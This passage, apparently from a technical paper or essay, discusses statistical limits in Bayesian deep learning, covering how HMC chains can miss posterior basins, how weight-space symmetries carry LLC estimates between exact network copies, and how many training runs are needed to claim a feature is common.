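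A low R̂ for predictions can't rule this out, because chains that start in the same way may all end up in similar places. If only 1% of starts lead to a basin with 99% of the posterior mass, three chains will all miss it 97% of the time, and they may still agree perfectly. Izmailov and colleagues concede that most of the mass could lie in a region they never found. This supports the objection that agreement between predictions doesn't prove the basin weights are correct, but the study contains no evidence that small basins received too much weight.

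### Treating one network as typical

Generalising from one network to its exact copies is safe. Reordering units and flipping signs preserve all distances in weight space, so the loss has the same shape around every copy. The LLC estimate and the loss kernel therefore carry over from one copy to another.

Networks trained from different random starts are rarely exact copies, as the ResNet-18 results show. Even if a low-loss path connects two networks or their predictions are similar, the loss may have a different shape around each, because the LLC also depends on how a network represents its function. A general claim about networks trained on a task therefore needs measurements on several of them. Some quantities may well be similar across networks. For instance, the LLC curves of the five small language models that Hoogland and colleagues trained had the same main stages, although nobody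 showed that the models computed the same function.

A few networks can support only a modest claim about how common a feature is. If a feature appears in all five independent runs, it could still be absent from up to 45% of all runs, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs that all show the feature. These percentages describe the results of a particular training procedure, and would describe the posterior only if training reached each kind of solution in proportion to its mass.

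The measurements also have to use the kind of data the claim is about. The ResNet-18s and the HMC chains both behaved less consistently on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. If an interpretability researcher finds the same structure in several networks using only text or images like the training data, that doesn't yet show that the networks will respond similarly to other inputs.
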